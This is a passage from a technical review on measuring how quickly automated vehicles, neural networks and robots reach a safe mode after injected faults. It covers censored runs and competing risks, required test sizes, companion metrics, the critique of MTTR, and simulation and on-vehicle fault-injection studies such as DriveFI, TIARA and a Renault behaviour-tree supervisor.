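Some runs never reach safe mode, so they have no finite time to include in an average. Many teams would leave those runs out, but then the average can improve when the system gets worse. For example, if the ten slowest runs instead never reached safe mode, the average time of the remaining runs would be shorter.

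A run is censored if observation ends before the system reaches safe mode. If the team stops recording after 30 seconds and the car is still rolling, they know only that its time to safe mode is longer than 30 seconds. *When the Clock Starts Ticking*, Lefler's analysis of how long businesses take to recover from disruptions, treats incidents still open on the cut-off date as censored.

If the car hits a lorry after 4 seconds, the collision is a competing event because the car can no longer reach safe mode on that run, however long the team keeps watching. Kim (2024), in *Competing risks data in clinical oncology*, similarly distinguishes cancer patients who die without an infection, and so can never develop one, from those whose follow-up has ended.

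The Kaplan–Meier method, the usual tool for censored data, gives wrong estimates if analysts enter competing events as censored. Kim gives an example of 81 patients who had received a stem-cell transplant after intensive treatment. The method put the three-year risk of death from the treatment at 58% and the risk of relapse at 50%. These add up to 108%, but the total should have been below 100% because the two outcomes were mutually exclusive and some patients had experienced neither. An analysis that allowed for competing events put the risk of death from the treatment at 50% and the risk of relapse at 30%.

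In an invented example of ten runs, four cars crash after 1 second, three reach safe mode after 2 seconds, and three are still moving when observation ends at 3 seconds. Three of the ten runs, or 30%, ended safely. If analysts censor the crashes, they drop those four runs and calculate three out of the remaining six, or 50%. The error arises because censoring in effect assumes that the crashed cars would have gone on to stop safely as often as the others.

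The correct quantity is the cumulative incidence. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* defines it as the chance that, by a given time, the event of interest has occurred and no competing event has. For safe mode, the estimate at time *t* is:

*F*(*t*) = Σ *S*ᵢ × *d*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ

The sum covers every moment up to *t* when at least one run reached safe mode. At each such moment, *n*ᵢ is the number of runs still under observation with no outcome yet, *d*ᵢ is the number that reach safe mode, and *S*ᵢ is the estimated probability that a run has neither reached safe mode nor crashed before then. In the example, *S* is 0.6 after the four crashes, and 0.6 × 3/6 gives the correct 30%.

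If the team watches every run for the same length of time and none ends early, the formula reduces to the number of runs that are safe by time *t* divided by the total number of runs. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* points out that the Kaplan–Meier method gives the same result when there are no competing events.

Some runs end before the system reaches safe mode, and the reason determines how the team should treat them. If a recorder loses power at random, the team can treat the run as censored. If a safety driver grabs the wheel because a crash looks imminent, the team should count the takeover as a competing event, because censoring the run would assume that the car was as likely to reach safe mode as the cars the driver left alone.

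The results fit on one graph, with time on the horizontal axis and the share of runs on the vertical axis. One line shows the share of runs that had reached safe mode by each time, and a second shows the share in which harm occurred first. The remaining runs had done neither by that time. A vertical line marks the deadline, and the height at which it crosses the first line is the share of runs that met it.

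### A comparison of two systems

The data in this comparison are invented. Two automated cars, A and B, each make 100 runs at low speed with a frozen camera feed. Safe mode is a standstill, the deadline is 3 seconds, and the team watches each run for 30 seconds.

| Time since the fault took effect | A: safe | A: harmed | A: unresolved | B: safe | B: unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 100 |
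| 1.0 s | 76 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 100 |
| 1.5 s | 96 | 0 | 4 | 25 | 75 |
| 2.0 s | 96 | 0 | 4 | 75 | 25 |
| 2.5 s | 96 | 0 | 4 | 100 | 0 |
| **3.0 s (deadline)** | **96** | **0** | **4** | **100** | **0** |
| 30 s | 96 | 3 | 1 | 100 | 0 |

Car B met the deadline in every run and took 2 seconds on average to stop. Car A missed the deadline in four runs, three of which ended in a collision, and averaged 1 second in the 96 runs in which it stopped safely. Reporting only the average times would make A look twice as good, because A's average leaves out the four failures.

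A deadline of 1.5 seconds would reverse the ranking, because by then A is safe in 96 runs and B in only 25. B's slower response does no harm when it has 3 seconds, but would be unacceptable in a situation that allows only 1.5.

If the team includes A's failures in its average by counting each failed run as lasting until the end of the observation period, the comparison with B depends on the length of that period. A averages 2.16 seconds with a 30-second period and appears slower than B, but it averages 1.36 seconds with a 10-second period and appears faster. The median can hide failures, because A's median is 1 second and would still be 1 second if 24 of the 100 runs had failed.

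A hundred runs each are also too few to establish that B is more reliable. If the two cars were equally likely to fail, all four failures would fall on the same car by chance about 12% of the time. A's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%, and B's could be as high as 3%. If 300 runs each produced 12 failures for A and none for B, a split that uneven would arise by chance less than once in 2,000 comparisons.

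### How many runs are enough

If a system fails in a proportion *p* of runs, the probability of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, 300 runs would all succeed only about 4.9% of the time. A team that sees no failures in 300 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For other numbers of runs, the bound is approximately 3/*n*, so 100 runs without a failure give a bound of 3% and 3,000 give 0.1%.

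The same arithmetic gives a limit on slow responses. PNNL's *Nonparametric (Distribution-Free) Tolerance Limits* uses it to decide whether a building is clean enough for people to return after contamination. To bound a percentile *P* with a risk of error α, the number of measurements is:

*n* = ln(α) / ln(*P*)

For the 99th percentile and 95% confidence, ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) is just over 298, so the team needs 299 runs. The slowest of them is then an upper bound on the time within which 99% of runs reach safe mode. The method works for any distribution of times, which is useful because response times are often heavily skewed. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) lists the runs needed for several other combinations:

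| Percentile | Confidence | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90th | 95% | 29 |
| 95th | 95% | 59 |
| 99th | 95% | 299 |
| 99th | 99% | 459 |

The slowest time can serve as the bound only if every run reaches safe mode, because one failure makes that time unknown or infinite. A team that wants to tolerate one failed run can plan for 473 runs and use the second-slowest time as its bound.

Before a test starts, the team has to decide how many failures to allow. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that if testers plan for no failures, see one and then extend the test, the chance of passing an unsafe system rises above the stated 5%. The testers instead have to treat the test as failed and start a new one, after changing the system if the failure was serious enough.

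A system can also take longer to reach safe mode than it did in the slowest run sampled. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) took the largest value from 59 simulated runs as its bound on the 95th percentile, then drew another 1,000 samples of 59. In 234 of them, the largest value exceeded the first bound. This is consistent with the method, which gives only 95% confidence that 95% of runs fall below the bound, so a rare run can still be far slower.

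All these figures hold only for the mix of faults the team sampled. Three hundred successful responses to frozen images provide no evidence of how the system responds when a camera slips in its mounting. *The Impact of Fault Models on Software Robustness Evaluations*, by Winter, Sârbu and colleagues, cites research in which the choice of fault types considerably influenced the results.

A system's overall failure rate depends on how often each type of fault occurs. Suppose a car succeeds in all 200 runs with a frozen image but fails in 10 of 100 runs with a slipped camera. Its failure rate in the test is 3.3%. If frozen images make up 95% of camera faults in service, the expected failure rate is 0.5%, but if the two faults are equally common, it is 5%. In *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993) developed a method that links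 injection results to the way faults occur in operation. If nobody yet knows how often each fault occurs in a new AI-enabled system, the team can publish separate results for each type so that others can apply their own weights.

### Measures to report alongside the time

A development team that has to minimise time to safe mode can do so in ways that make the system worse. Five companion measures expose this:

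| Companion measure | What a short time could otherwise hide |
|---|---|
| False trips | The monitor reacts to every brief glitch |
| Detection coverage | The system misses many faults, and those runs drop out of the average |
| Harm during the transition | The car brakes so hard that the vehicle behind hits it |
| Capability kept | The system shuts down when a lower speed would have been enough |
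| Time to return to service | The system stops at once but needs a technician to restart it |

A team can count false trips only if it also runs the system with no fault present. The injection equipment should stay connected but inactive during these runs, in case it sets off the monitor itself.

The number of fault-free runs or kilometres can be very large. Betschinske and colleagues work through an example from ISO 21448 in which an automatic emergency brake must not brake by mistake more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The required test distance without a false braking event is −ln(α) divided by the acceptable rate per kilometre. At 95% confidence (α = 0.05), an acceptable rate of one event in 100,000 km would require about 300,000 km without a false braking event.

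Johnson and colleagues calculate detection coverage by dividing the probability of the failures a system can detect by the probability of all failures that could defeat its goal. Suppose 70% of a camera's faults are frozen images, 20% are black images and 10% are slipped mountings. A monitor that can detect only the first two has a coverage of 90%, however quickly it responds to them. Johnson and colleagues count the missing 10% against the system as a whole, since it would be unfair to judge an individual monitor on faults it cannot detect.

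Comparing percentages can mislead when faults strike some systems more often than others. Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015), in *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, examine such comparisons for programs with added protection against hardware errors. This protection often makes a program larger and slower, which exposes it to more bit flips. For example, an unprotected program that suffers 100 bit flips a year and fails in 20% of cases fails 20 times a year. A protected version that suffers 300 and fails in 10% of cases fails 30 times, despite its lower percentage.

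Harm during the transition includes near misses. *High-Dimensional Fault Tolerance Testing of Highly Automated Vehicles Based on Low-Rank Models* scores each run by how close the car came to a collision, measured as the time remaining before impact, or by the severity of the collision if there was one. Two cars that both stop in 2 seconds can receive very different scores if one forced another driver to swerve.

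Capability kept could be measured as the share of its normal speed that a car can still use, or the share of its tasks that an agent can still perform. Keeping more capability can lengthen the time to safe mode, because stopping is often simpler than finding out which functions are still safe to use.

### The criticism of mean time to recovery

Operators of online services have long tracked time to return to service through its average, called mean time to recovery or MTTR. Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report that Google published in 2021, argues that this average is poorly suited to decisions about production incidents. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running.)

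Davidovič ran a simulation on incident data from three companies. The datasets contained 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents, according to slides from VOID, a project that collects public incident reports. The simulation repeatedly drew two random groups of incidents and shortened every incident in one group by 10%, as if the company had bought a tool that worked. It then compared the groups' average durations.

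FireHydrant's *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* quotes results from simulations of a tool that shortened every incident. Average incident duration still rose in 38% of simulations for the first company, 40% for the second and 20% for the third. The average also improved in some simulations where nothing had changed. Incident durations are so skewed that a few very long ones can outweigh a modest improvement in all the others.

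Benninghoff (2025), in *Measuring Incident Duration*, ran a similar simulation to find out how many incidents are needed to detect an improvement. Half of the simulated incidents lasted less than about 70 minutes, but one in 20 lasted more than 9 hours. Benninghoff replaced the ordinary average with the geometric mean, which is less sensitive to very long incidents, and counted an improvement as detected only if it was statistically significant.

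| Incidents in each group | True reduction in duration | Simulations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 47% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 76% |
| 4,000 | 10% | 96% |
| 100 | 25% | 38% |
| 100 | 50% | 97% |

A company with 100 incidents a year would need 80 years of data to confirm a 10% improvement in mean incident duration, 40 from before the change and 40 from after. VOID's reports conclude that organisations should stop using such averages. Benninghoff agrees that they should stop using the mean but would keep measuring durations, because a company can detect large improvements within two years, and 80 companies can together collect 80 years' worth of data in one year.

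*Meet Alice. Alice is impatient* (Brooker, 2026) adds that the average outage length understates what customers experience, because more customers run into a long outage than a short one. In Brooker's example, half of all outages last under 30 minutes and one in 100 lasts more than 10 hours. The average outage lasts just over an hour, but Brooker estimates that the outage a customer runs into lasts around 6 hours on average. A customer who arrives partway through waits about 3 hours on average for it to end.

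Fault injection avoids part of this problem because engineers can repeat the same fault under the same conditions, which they can't do with incident data. If a car's stopping times vary by about 10% from run to run, about 25 runs per system can detect a 10% difference in stopping time as reliably as 4,000 incidents per group did in Benninghoff's simulation. Detecting rare failures still takes many more runs, because the true failure rate could be as high as 11% even after 25 runs without a failure.

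## Simulated faults in neural networks and driving software

Measuring rare failures takes hundreds or thousands of runs, which a simulator can provide without endangering anyone. Some simulation studies inject faults into a single component, such as a neural network, and measure how often its output changes. Others put the faulty component into a simulated vehicle to test whether the changed output causes a dangerous situation. Most of these studies count bad outcomes, and only a few measure the timing of the events that lead to them.

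### How a bit flip spreads through a network

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, the numbers the network learned in training, adds up the results and passes the total to the next layer. A bit flip changes a single 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0, in a stored number. Cosmic radiation or a low supply voltage can cause bit flips in a computer's memory.

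The damage depends on which bit flips. Many networks store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets the scale), and 23 for the digits. If a weight is 0.5, flipping the lowest digit bit changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

If a fault makes a weight large enough, that weight's term outweighs all the other terms in its neuron's total. Every neuron in the next layer that uses the total then receives a wrong input, so the error can spread to more neurons with each layer.

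Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks Within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, studied the effects of such errors on Learning by Cheating, a research system that drives a simulated car. Its network turns each camera image into five waypoints for the car to follow. In one test, a fault displaced only one waypoint. The car followed a curve fitted through all five, took a corner too wide and hit a wall. This was a silent failure, because the network's output had the right form.

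They also examined four corrupted versions of the network, with and without a protection method called Ranger. Ranger records the smallest and largest neuron outputs during fault-free driving and clips any later value outside that range.

| Layer with the fault | Accidents without Ranger | Accidents with Ranger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 30 | 100% | 0% |
| 37 | 100% | 100% |
| 38 | 84.7% | 78.4% |

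Clipping worked for the faults in layers 10 and 30 but not for those in layers 37 and 38. Those two layers are at the end of the network, so the clipped value, which is still far from the correct one, goes almost directly into the output. The four faults illustrate the mechanism, but they are too few to give an accident rate for each layer.

### Why many flips have no effect

Engineers call a fault masked if it does not change the result. Flipping a low-order bit in a network weight changes the weight too little to matter. A larger change may also be masked if the weight has little influence on the output, or if the network does not use that weight for the current input. For example, the driving model Learning by Cheating has separate branches for turning left, turning right, going straight and following the lane. A fault in the left-turn branch is dormant until the car has to turn left.

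Meta measures masking with a "parameter vulnerability factor", the probability that corrupting a particular parameter, such as a weight, leads to an incorrect output. Engineers estimate it by injecting many random faults and counting the wrong outputs. They can calculate it for one weight or a group of weights, then store the most vulnerable weights in better-protected hardware.

In Meta's example, the experimenters injected between 1 and 128 random bit flips into an open-source recommendation model during each inference (one calculation of an output). A single flip in the model's final layers made the output wrong in 0.4% of cases. The error rate was lower for the model's large lookup tables, because each request reads only a few entries and flips in the others don't affect its output.

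With 128 flips, the factor rose to 40% for the final layers and 10% for the early ones. The higher figure is what one would expect if each flip acted independently with a 0.4% chance of causing an error:

1 − 0.996¹²⁸ ≈ 40%

Meta's announcement does not give the number of injections. The measure counts wrong outputs and includes no timing data. It also assumes a flip has happened, so it does not predict how often a service will produce wrong outputs.

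Meta attributes the final layers' greater vulnerability to the lack of later layers to mask an error. Schmedding and colleagues, by contrast, found that faults in earlier layers did more damage. An early error passes through more layers, where it can fade or spread, and a large error is more likely to spread. The difference may also come from the choice of faults, since Meta's flips were random and Schmedding and colleagues concentrated on a few important weights.

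### Stuck bits in a battery-charge estimator

Faults in a network's inputs can be dormant too. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) tested a network that estimates a car battery's remaining charge from its voltage, current and temperature. An estimate that is too low can lead to overcharging, and the battery may then overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

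Each test kept one bit of one input stuck at 0 or 1 while the battery discharged. The experimenters tested both values for 62 of the 64 bits in each of the three inputs, for a total of 372 faults. They left out the first two bits because changing them could produce numbers large enough to crash the program. They measured the difference between the network's estimates with and without each fault, but did not time a response.

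Faults in the voltage input caused the largest output errors, followed by current and then temperature. Bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs, but these temperature faults changed the estimates least. The size of an input error therefore did not reliably predict the size of the output error.

Some faults had no effect until the battery had partly discharged. The program scales all inputs to between 0 and 1. When the scaled voltage is above 0.5, its eleventh bit is already 1, so a fault that holds the bit at 1 changes nothing. The scaled voltage falls below 0.5 at about 44% charge, and the same fault then multiplies the reading by four, turning 0.4 into 1.6. If a tester timed detection from injection, the result would include more than half of the discharge, when the fault had no effect.

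The proposed design also has a conventional monitor that can block the network's estimate, but Skoglund and colleagues have not yet tested it. The monitor also uses voltage and temperature, so it needs a source of information independent of the network's, as a simplex monitor does.

### The openpilot campaign of 2018

*Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* is an early vehicle-level study that includes timing. Researchers at the University of Virginia corrupted the radar, camera, speed and steering data that openpilot receives. They simulated five situations in which the car followed another vehicle, starting at 60 mph.

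The study compared two ways of deciding when to inject a fault. One was to pick a random moment in the drive, and the other was to inject the fault under conditions that a hazard analysis had identified as dangerous, such as the car closing in on the vehicle ahead with too small a gap. A run counted as hazardous if the car got too close to the vehicle ahead, stopped for no reason or left its lane.

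| | Guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Faults injected | 5,640 | 5,640 |
| Faults that took effect | 3,678 | 5,640 |
| Runs with a hazard | 1,316 | 1,634 |
| Hazards as a share of faults that took effect | 35.8% | 29.0% |
| Hazardous runs with no alert | 402 | 877 |

The researchers concluded that guided injection covers hazards somewhat better, and said that larger experiments should check this. The advantage depends on leaving out the guided faults whose trigger condition never occurred. When all 5,640 injections are counted, the guided method produced a hazard in 23% of runs, a smaller share than the random method did. Random faults also lasted until the end of the drive, while guided ones stopped when the dangerous condition ended.

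The average interval between the first alert and the hazard ranged from 2.71 to 6.08 seconds, depending on the situation. The researchers compared this with an average driver reaction time of about 1.8 seconds and concluded that drivers generally have enough time. The interval, which they call "reaction time", is how long the driver has to respond, not how long the system takes to reach safe mode.

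The averages leave out the 30.5% of guided hazards that came with no alert, and they do not show how many alerts came less than 1.8 seconds before the hazard. When radar or camera data disappeared, openpilot alerted the driver and stopped controlling the car without slowing it down first. The car had no safe mode of its own, so its safety depended on the driver.

Openpilot's vision software was not open-source, so the researchers built a substitute to find the lane markings. Simulated rain led to a hazard in 130 of the 140 guided tests in which it took effect, and simulated fog did so in none of 139. These figures are for the substitute and may not apply to cars that used the real software.

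### How DriveFI selects a fault

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) presented DriveFI, a tool that predicts which faults will be dangerous before anyone simulates them. The researchers used it on driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu.

DriveFI measures danger by a safety margin, which is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needs to stop. In the earlier braking example, this margin was 37.5 metres. DriveFI also calculates a similar margin for sideways movement, treating lane edges as obstacles.

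To predict how a fault will change the margin, it uses a Bayesian network, a model that links variables by probabilities. The links follow the flow of data through the driving software, from perception through planning to the throttle, brakes and steering. Jha and colleagues fitted the probabilities to simulated drives with and without random faults. The selection then works as follows:

1. Simulate the drive without faults and record the software's variables at every camera frame.
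2. Take one frame and one possible fault, such as full throttle, and force that variable to its faulty value in the Bayesian network.
3. Predict the car's most likely speed, position and direction one time step later.
4. Calculate the stopping distance and the safety margin from that prediction.
5. Keep the fault if the margin was positive without it and is zero or negative with it.
6. Run only the selected faults in the full simulator.

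Forcing the variable in the second step is different from observing it. Driving software normally accelerates when the road is clear, so treating full throttle as an observation might lead the model to infer that the road was clear. Forcing the value removes the variable's links to its usual causes but keeps the links to its effects.

Jha and colleagues show why the timing of a fault matters with the example of a car travelling at 33.5 m/s. Another driver moves into its lane, and the safety margin falls from 20 metres to 2. If a fault raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment, the car can no longer brake in time. Random injection would rarely place a fault at such a moment.

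### DriveFI compared with random injection

Each simulated drive with Baidu's software had 2,400 frames, and the team considered 41 types of fault, which gives 98,400 possible injections. Simulating all of them would have taken 615 days. DriveFI searched three such drives in less than four hours and selected 561 faults. When the team simulated these, 460 (82%) caused a hazard, meaning the car came within a metre of an obstacle or left its lane. About 5,000 random injections, run over several weeks, caused no hazards.

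Jha and colleagues describe this as a 3,690-fold acceleration, comparing 615 days with the four hours spent selecting faults. Simulating the selected faults took another 54 hours. Including that time reduces the acceleration to about 250-fold, which is still enough to make the search practical.

The comparison with random injection is also not fully direct. Based on the 460 hazardous faults that DriveFI found, about eight of 5,000 faults drawn evenly from the candidates in the three drives should have caused hazards. The random tests caused none, which suggests that they used a milder mix of faults. They included 2,400 tests with bit flips in the graphics processor running NVIDIA's software, whereas the selected faults were all tested on Baidu's.

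Even so, the random tests show that a complete driving system can mask many faults. Only 1.9% of the bit flips in the graphics processor changed a command to the throttle, brakes or steering, and the car recovered every time. New sensor data arrived several times a second and replaced the corrupted results. Other sensors could compensate for a wrong reading, and the controller smoothed out sudden changes.

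A further 7.35% of these flips made the driving software crash or hang. Jha and colleagues expected backup systems to handle such cases, so they did not treat them as hazards. Time to safe mode would matter most for these faults, but the researchers judged safety by distance and did not time a response.

### Targeting the most important weights

Schmedding and colleagues searched for dangerous faults inside Openpilot's driving network. The network has about 5.8 million weights of 32 bits each, so a single bit flip could occur in about 186 million places. The team scored each weight by multiplying its value by its gradient and squaring the result. The gradient indicates how strongly a small change in the weight affects the network's error.

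They then flipped two bits in one weight at a time, an error that common error-correcting memory can detect but can't repair. The tests covered 1,000 random fault locations, the 500 weights with the highest scores and the top 50. Fault-free drives produced no hazards in either system.

| Weights with faults | Learning by Cheating: hazard | Openpilot: hazard | Openpilot: control returned to driver |
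|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.9% | 2.6% | 21.4% |
| Top 500 | 12% | 10.8% | 21.0% |
| Top 50 | 14% | 22.7% | 18.3% |

In openpilot, faults in the top 50 weights caused hazards almost nine times as often as random faults, but the system returned control to the driver slightly less often. Its safety checks were therefore no better at catching the more dangerous faults. Every hazard in Learning by Cheating ended in an accident because that system has no alerts or safety checks. Accidents with openpilot were rare, at 0.5% or less, but that rate depends on the driver taking over when asked.

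The team also recorded the time until the car crossed a lane line, entered a hazard or returned control to the driver. Hazards in Learning by Cheating occurred 1 to 2 seconds into the drive. With random faults in openpilot, hazards typically occurred after 5 to 10 seconds, and the car usually returned control to the driver at around 10 seconds.

The team loaded the corrupted network before each drive began, so these figures include time when the fault had no effect and are not detection times.

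### The two steps of TIARA

*Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems* (Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2025) describes TIARA, a method developed at the Politecnico di Torino to narrow the search. TIARA first tests every weight on still images, which takes little computation, and then simulates driving only with the worst faults.

They applied it to a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane and uses a network called YOLOP to find the lane lines. In the first step, they flipped the most significant bit of each of the network's 7.9 million weights, one at a time. For each of nine combinations of road and weather, they ran the faulty network on three images and measured how far its estimate of the lane centre moved. In the second step, they took the 1,000 most harmful faults for each combination and ran a 23-second simulated drive with each fault, for a total of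 9,000 drives.

In the second step, the share of faults that led to a critical failure, in which the car left its lane, ranged from 0.2% in daylight to 0.9% in rain, where water droplets also disturbed the camera image. The steering controller compensated for the other faults.

These percentages apply only to the faults selected as the worst in the first step. If that selection was correct, only about one in a million of all the flips would push the car out of its lane, even in rain. Hegde and colleagues checked the selection by simulating 200 faults with a low impact on the still images and 200 with none. In both groups, the car drove much as it did without faults.

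In the lane-centring tests, the car travelled at only 12 km/h, which gave the controller more time to correct errors. Hegde and colleagues expect more failures at higher speeds. Many faults disturbed the drive without pushing the car out of its lane. When another vehicle cut in at night, 70% of the faults in the second step raised the peak steering angle to more than 1.5 times its normal value.

A fault can also count as masked because the test doesn't measure the output it affects. Flips in layers 15 to 33 of YOLOP never moved the lane centre, partly because some of those layers help detect other vehicles and drivable road. A flip there could still make YOLOP miss a vehicle, but a test of lane position would not reveal it.

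TIARA needed about one-fortieth of the computing time of simulating a drive for every flip. The team then repeated ten of the faults with the network running on an embedded computer of the kind used in vehicles, connected to the simulated car. Two of the ten made the car leave its lane, the same number as in the pure simulation. Ten faults are a small sample, and the road, camera and car were still simulated.

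Hegde and colleagues measured how far the car strayed and how hard it steered, but did not time the response, although their recordings contain some of the information needed to do so. In one run, the lane error appeared 6.75 seconds into the drive and the car's deviation peaked at 9.15 seconds. If a safe mode were defined, the recordings could also show whether and when the car reached it.

### Robot faults in EAST

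Some recent work extends the method from cars to robots. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) injects faults into robots that learned to handle objects. It uses digital twins, detailed virtual copies of physical systems, so that a dropped object or badly timed movement can't damage a real robot.

EAST has eight types of fault, which affect what the robot sees, the instructions it receives, the objects around it, its actions or their timing. One fault swaps the roles of two objects in the instruction. Another makes the robot release an object before the receiver is ready. The program checks that each fault took effect, then assesses safety separately from task completion.

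Tian and colleagues tested two robot-control models on six tasks. Because not every fault suits every task, there were 74 possible combinations of task, model and fault type. EAST included all 74 in each of five repetitions and obtained valid evidence for 63 of them.

In 82 valid runs, the robot completed its task despite a safety violation. A test that recorded only task success would have counted all 82 as successes. Time to safe mode can also miss harm unless testers separately report what happens during the transition.

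Unlike DriveFI, EAST exposed safety problems at a rate close to that of choosing valid faults at random. A method that followed simple rules also had a similar rate. EAST's advantage was that it covered a broader range of the possible faults, which matters when testers want to know what they have not yet tried.

The main results are counts and rates, not response times. Even a timing fault that delays one robot arm sets the delay at four calls to the control model, not a fixed number of seconds. To compare that delay with a deadline, testers would need to know how long each call takes on the real robot.

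### Faults that the tools cannot inject

All these experiments depend on having a way to create the fault. Yu and colleagues compared the failures that people have reported in AI systems with the faults that existing tools can inject. Their comparisons for the five software layers give these totals:

| Layer | Failure types | Types no listed tool can inject | Examples of missing types |
|---|---|---|---|
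| Service that users see | 9 | 2 | Defective code, wrong configuration |
| Model | 10 | 0 | None |
| Framework, such as PyTorch | 6 | 4 | Misused interfaces, poor performance |
| Toolkit for programming GPUs | 11 | 5 | Use of freed memory, failed links between GPUs |
| Platform that schedules the work | 11 | 6 | Memory leaks, competition for GPUs |

The tools did not cover 17 of the 47 fault types. A type counts as covered if at least one tool can inject something like it, and all types are weighted equally, however often they occur. The survey dates from 2024, so newer tools may cover some of the missing types.

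Yu and colleagues found that fault-injection tools for AI frameworks mainly flip bits or alter the arrays of numbers that pass through a network. Everyday failures can be quite different. In a study they cite of failed deep-learning jobs, running out of GPU memory accounted for 65% of the failures specific to deep learning.

Tests that use only bit flips could make detection look faster than it would be in service. A bit flip in a weight usually changes the network's output without slowing it down, but a memory leak or competition for a GPU can delay the driving software, and also its monitor if both run on the same computer.

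### What simulation can establish

The strongest reason to use simulation is that it can repeat dangerous faults thousands of times. Nobody could safely stage 300 motorway tests in which a car accelerates just after another driver has cut in. In a simulator, testers can recreate the same moment, change only the fault and compare the result with a fault-free run. A TIARA drive took about 13 seconds to compute, so the 300 runs needed to bound a failure rate at about 1% would take little more than an hour.

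This makes simulation well suited to finding weaknesses and checking whether a software change removes them. The team can rerun every fault that caused a hazard, then run a new random set to check whether the change has created problems elsewhere.

Failure rates from simulation are harder to apply to real driving. Targeted methods such as DriveFI are designed to find dangerous cases, so DriveFI's 82% is not the chance that a fault in service will cause a hazard. Even a random sample represents only the faults, roads and weather in the simulator. For example, DriveFI's stopping-distance calculation leaves out skidding and the condition of the road.

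Times measured in a simulator may not match the time a real computer needs. The openpilot researchers slowed their simulator to keep it in step with their lane detector, and each 30-second drive took about four and a half minutes. If a simulator waits for the software to finish each calculation, slow software can appear to respond instantly. Running the software on the vehicle's own computer, with the simulator running in real time, would include the computing delay, but measuring how long the brakes, tyres and sensors take still requires a physical vehicle.

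## Timed safe stops on vehicles, aircraft and robots

Brakes, motors and people account for much of the time to safe mode, and engineers have to measure these delays on real equipment. Most experiments with physical systems time only part of the interval, such as how long it takes to detect a fault, to stop, or for a driver to take back control.

### How the behaviour-tree supervisor works

*Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* comes closest to timing the whole sequence on a real car. Researchers from Renault and the Polytechnic University of Catalonia added a safety supervisor to an automated Renault Mégane. They built it as a behaviour tree, a program that runs a series of checks and uses the result of each one to decide which branch to follow next.

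The researchers wrote a tool that generates the tree from two documents that engineers already prepare under ISO 26262. The first is a fault tree, a diagram of the events that can combine to cause a hazard. The second is a hazard analysis, which rates the hazards in each driving situation and, in this project, also lists the safe state for each one. The finished supervisor repeats the same cycle while the car drives:

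1. Identify the current driving situation.
2. Check for the events that could cause a hazard in that situation.
3. If the checks find a hazard, carry out the matching response until the car is safe.

The supervisor applies the fault tree's logic directly. If two events must occur together to cause a hazard, it checks for both. If either event alone can cause the hazard, it stops checking as soon as it finds one.

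The checks run one after another, so their order affects detection time. The tool checks hazards with the highest safety rating first and, for each hazard, starts with the most probable causes. In the most demanding situation, the car is on a busy one-lane road in bad weather while pedestrians try to cross. Failing to follow the speed limit or the planned path there has the highest rating and triggers immediate emergency braking.

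Engineers still have to write each check and response by hand. The first version of the speed check caused many false trips. Whenever the driving software lowered the target speed for a bend or an obstacle, the car briefly exceeded the new target, and the supervisor treated this as a fault. The researchers therefore had to adjust how long the car could exceed the target before the supervisor reacted.

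### Detection times on the Mégane

The researchers injected faults first in simulation and then on the car at Renault's facilities in Spain. They ran 47 tests with a single fault and 33 with several faults at once. The paper describes only two of the seven events in words. Event 13 is driving faster than the road limit or the planned speed, and event 15 is leaving the planned path.

| Event | Average detection time | Correctly identified |
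|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.115 s | 100% |
| 11 | 0.127 s | 100% |
| 12A | 0.135 s | 90% |
| 12B | 0.147 s | 95% |
| 13 (speed) | 0.098 s | 88% |
| 14 | 0.108 s | 86% |
| 15 (path) | 0.102 s | 97% |

The fastest and slowest averages differ by 0.049 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 centimetres, so the order of the checks made little practical difference here. The fastest check was not the most reliable, since the supervisor identified speed faults correctly in only 88% of cases.

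In most errors, the supervisor confused one fault with another. For example, it classified event 14 as event 13 in 14% of cases. Such a mistake does no harm if both faults require the same response. The errors on event 12A are more worrying, because the supervisor classified it as normal driving in 6% of cases, which would not trigger a response.

The researchers counted any detection that took longer than 0.5 seconds as a miss. A fault detected after 0.6 seconds therefore counts the same as one the supervisor never detects, although a car at 50 km/h travels only about 8 metres in that time. The paper does not state whether the average detection times include the late detections. If they don't, the true averages are longer.

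The supervisor can also identify only one fault at a time. When several occur together, it responds to the first one it checks, which may not be the one that needs the strongest response.

### Why gradual faults take longer to detect

The paper's timed stop comes from the run in which a constant steering command pushed the car off its path. In one passage, the researchers report that the car stopped completely 1.07 seconds after detection, and in another they give 1.25 seconds. They do not explain the difference. The car may have reached a standstill at 1.07 seconds, and the supervisor may have ended the braking command at 1.25 seconds.

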